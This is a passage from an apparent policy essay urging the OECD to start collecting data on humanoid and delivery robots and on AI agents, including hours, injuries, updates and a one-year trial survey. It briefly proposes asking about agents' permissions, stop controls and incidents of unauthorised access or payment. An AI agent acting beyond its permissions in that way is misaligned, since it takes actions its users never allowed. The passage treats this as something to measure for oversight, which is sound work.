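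But hours, injuries and software updates will mean much the same in 2030 as they do now. The OECD can count them for a fixed list of products, such as humanoids and delivery robots, without defining "embodied AI". ICAO's database has also changed over time to include categories that other groups had developed for flight phases and accident types.

Waiting also risks losing data, because it may be impossible to reconstruct the early robots' hours later if nobody records them now. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times as high as a year earlier, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 a year by 2030.

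The OECD could start the robot module as a one-year trial with a few manufacturers and users, and drop any question that they couldn't answer consistently. For agents, it could begin by asking about permissions, stop controls and incidents of unauthorised access or payment. It could ask for incident rates after companies had tested a few definitions of a task.
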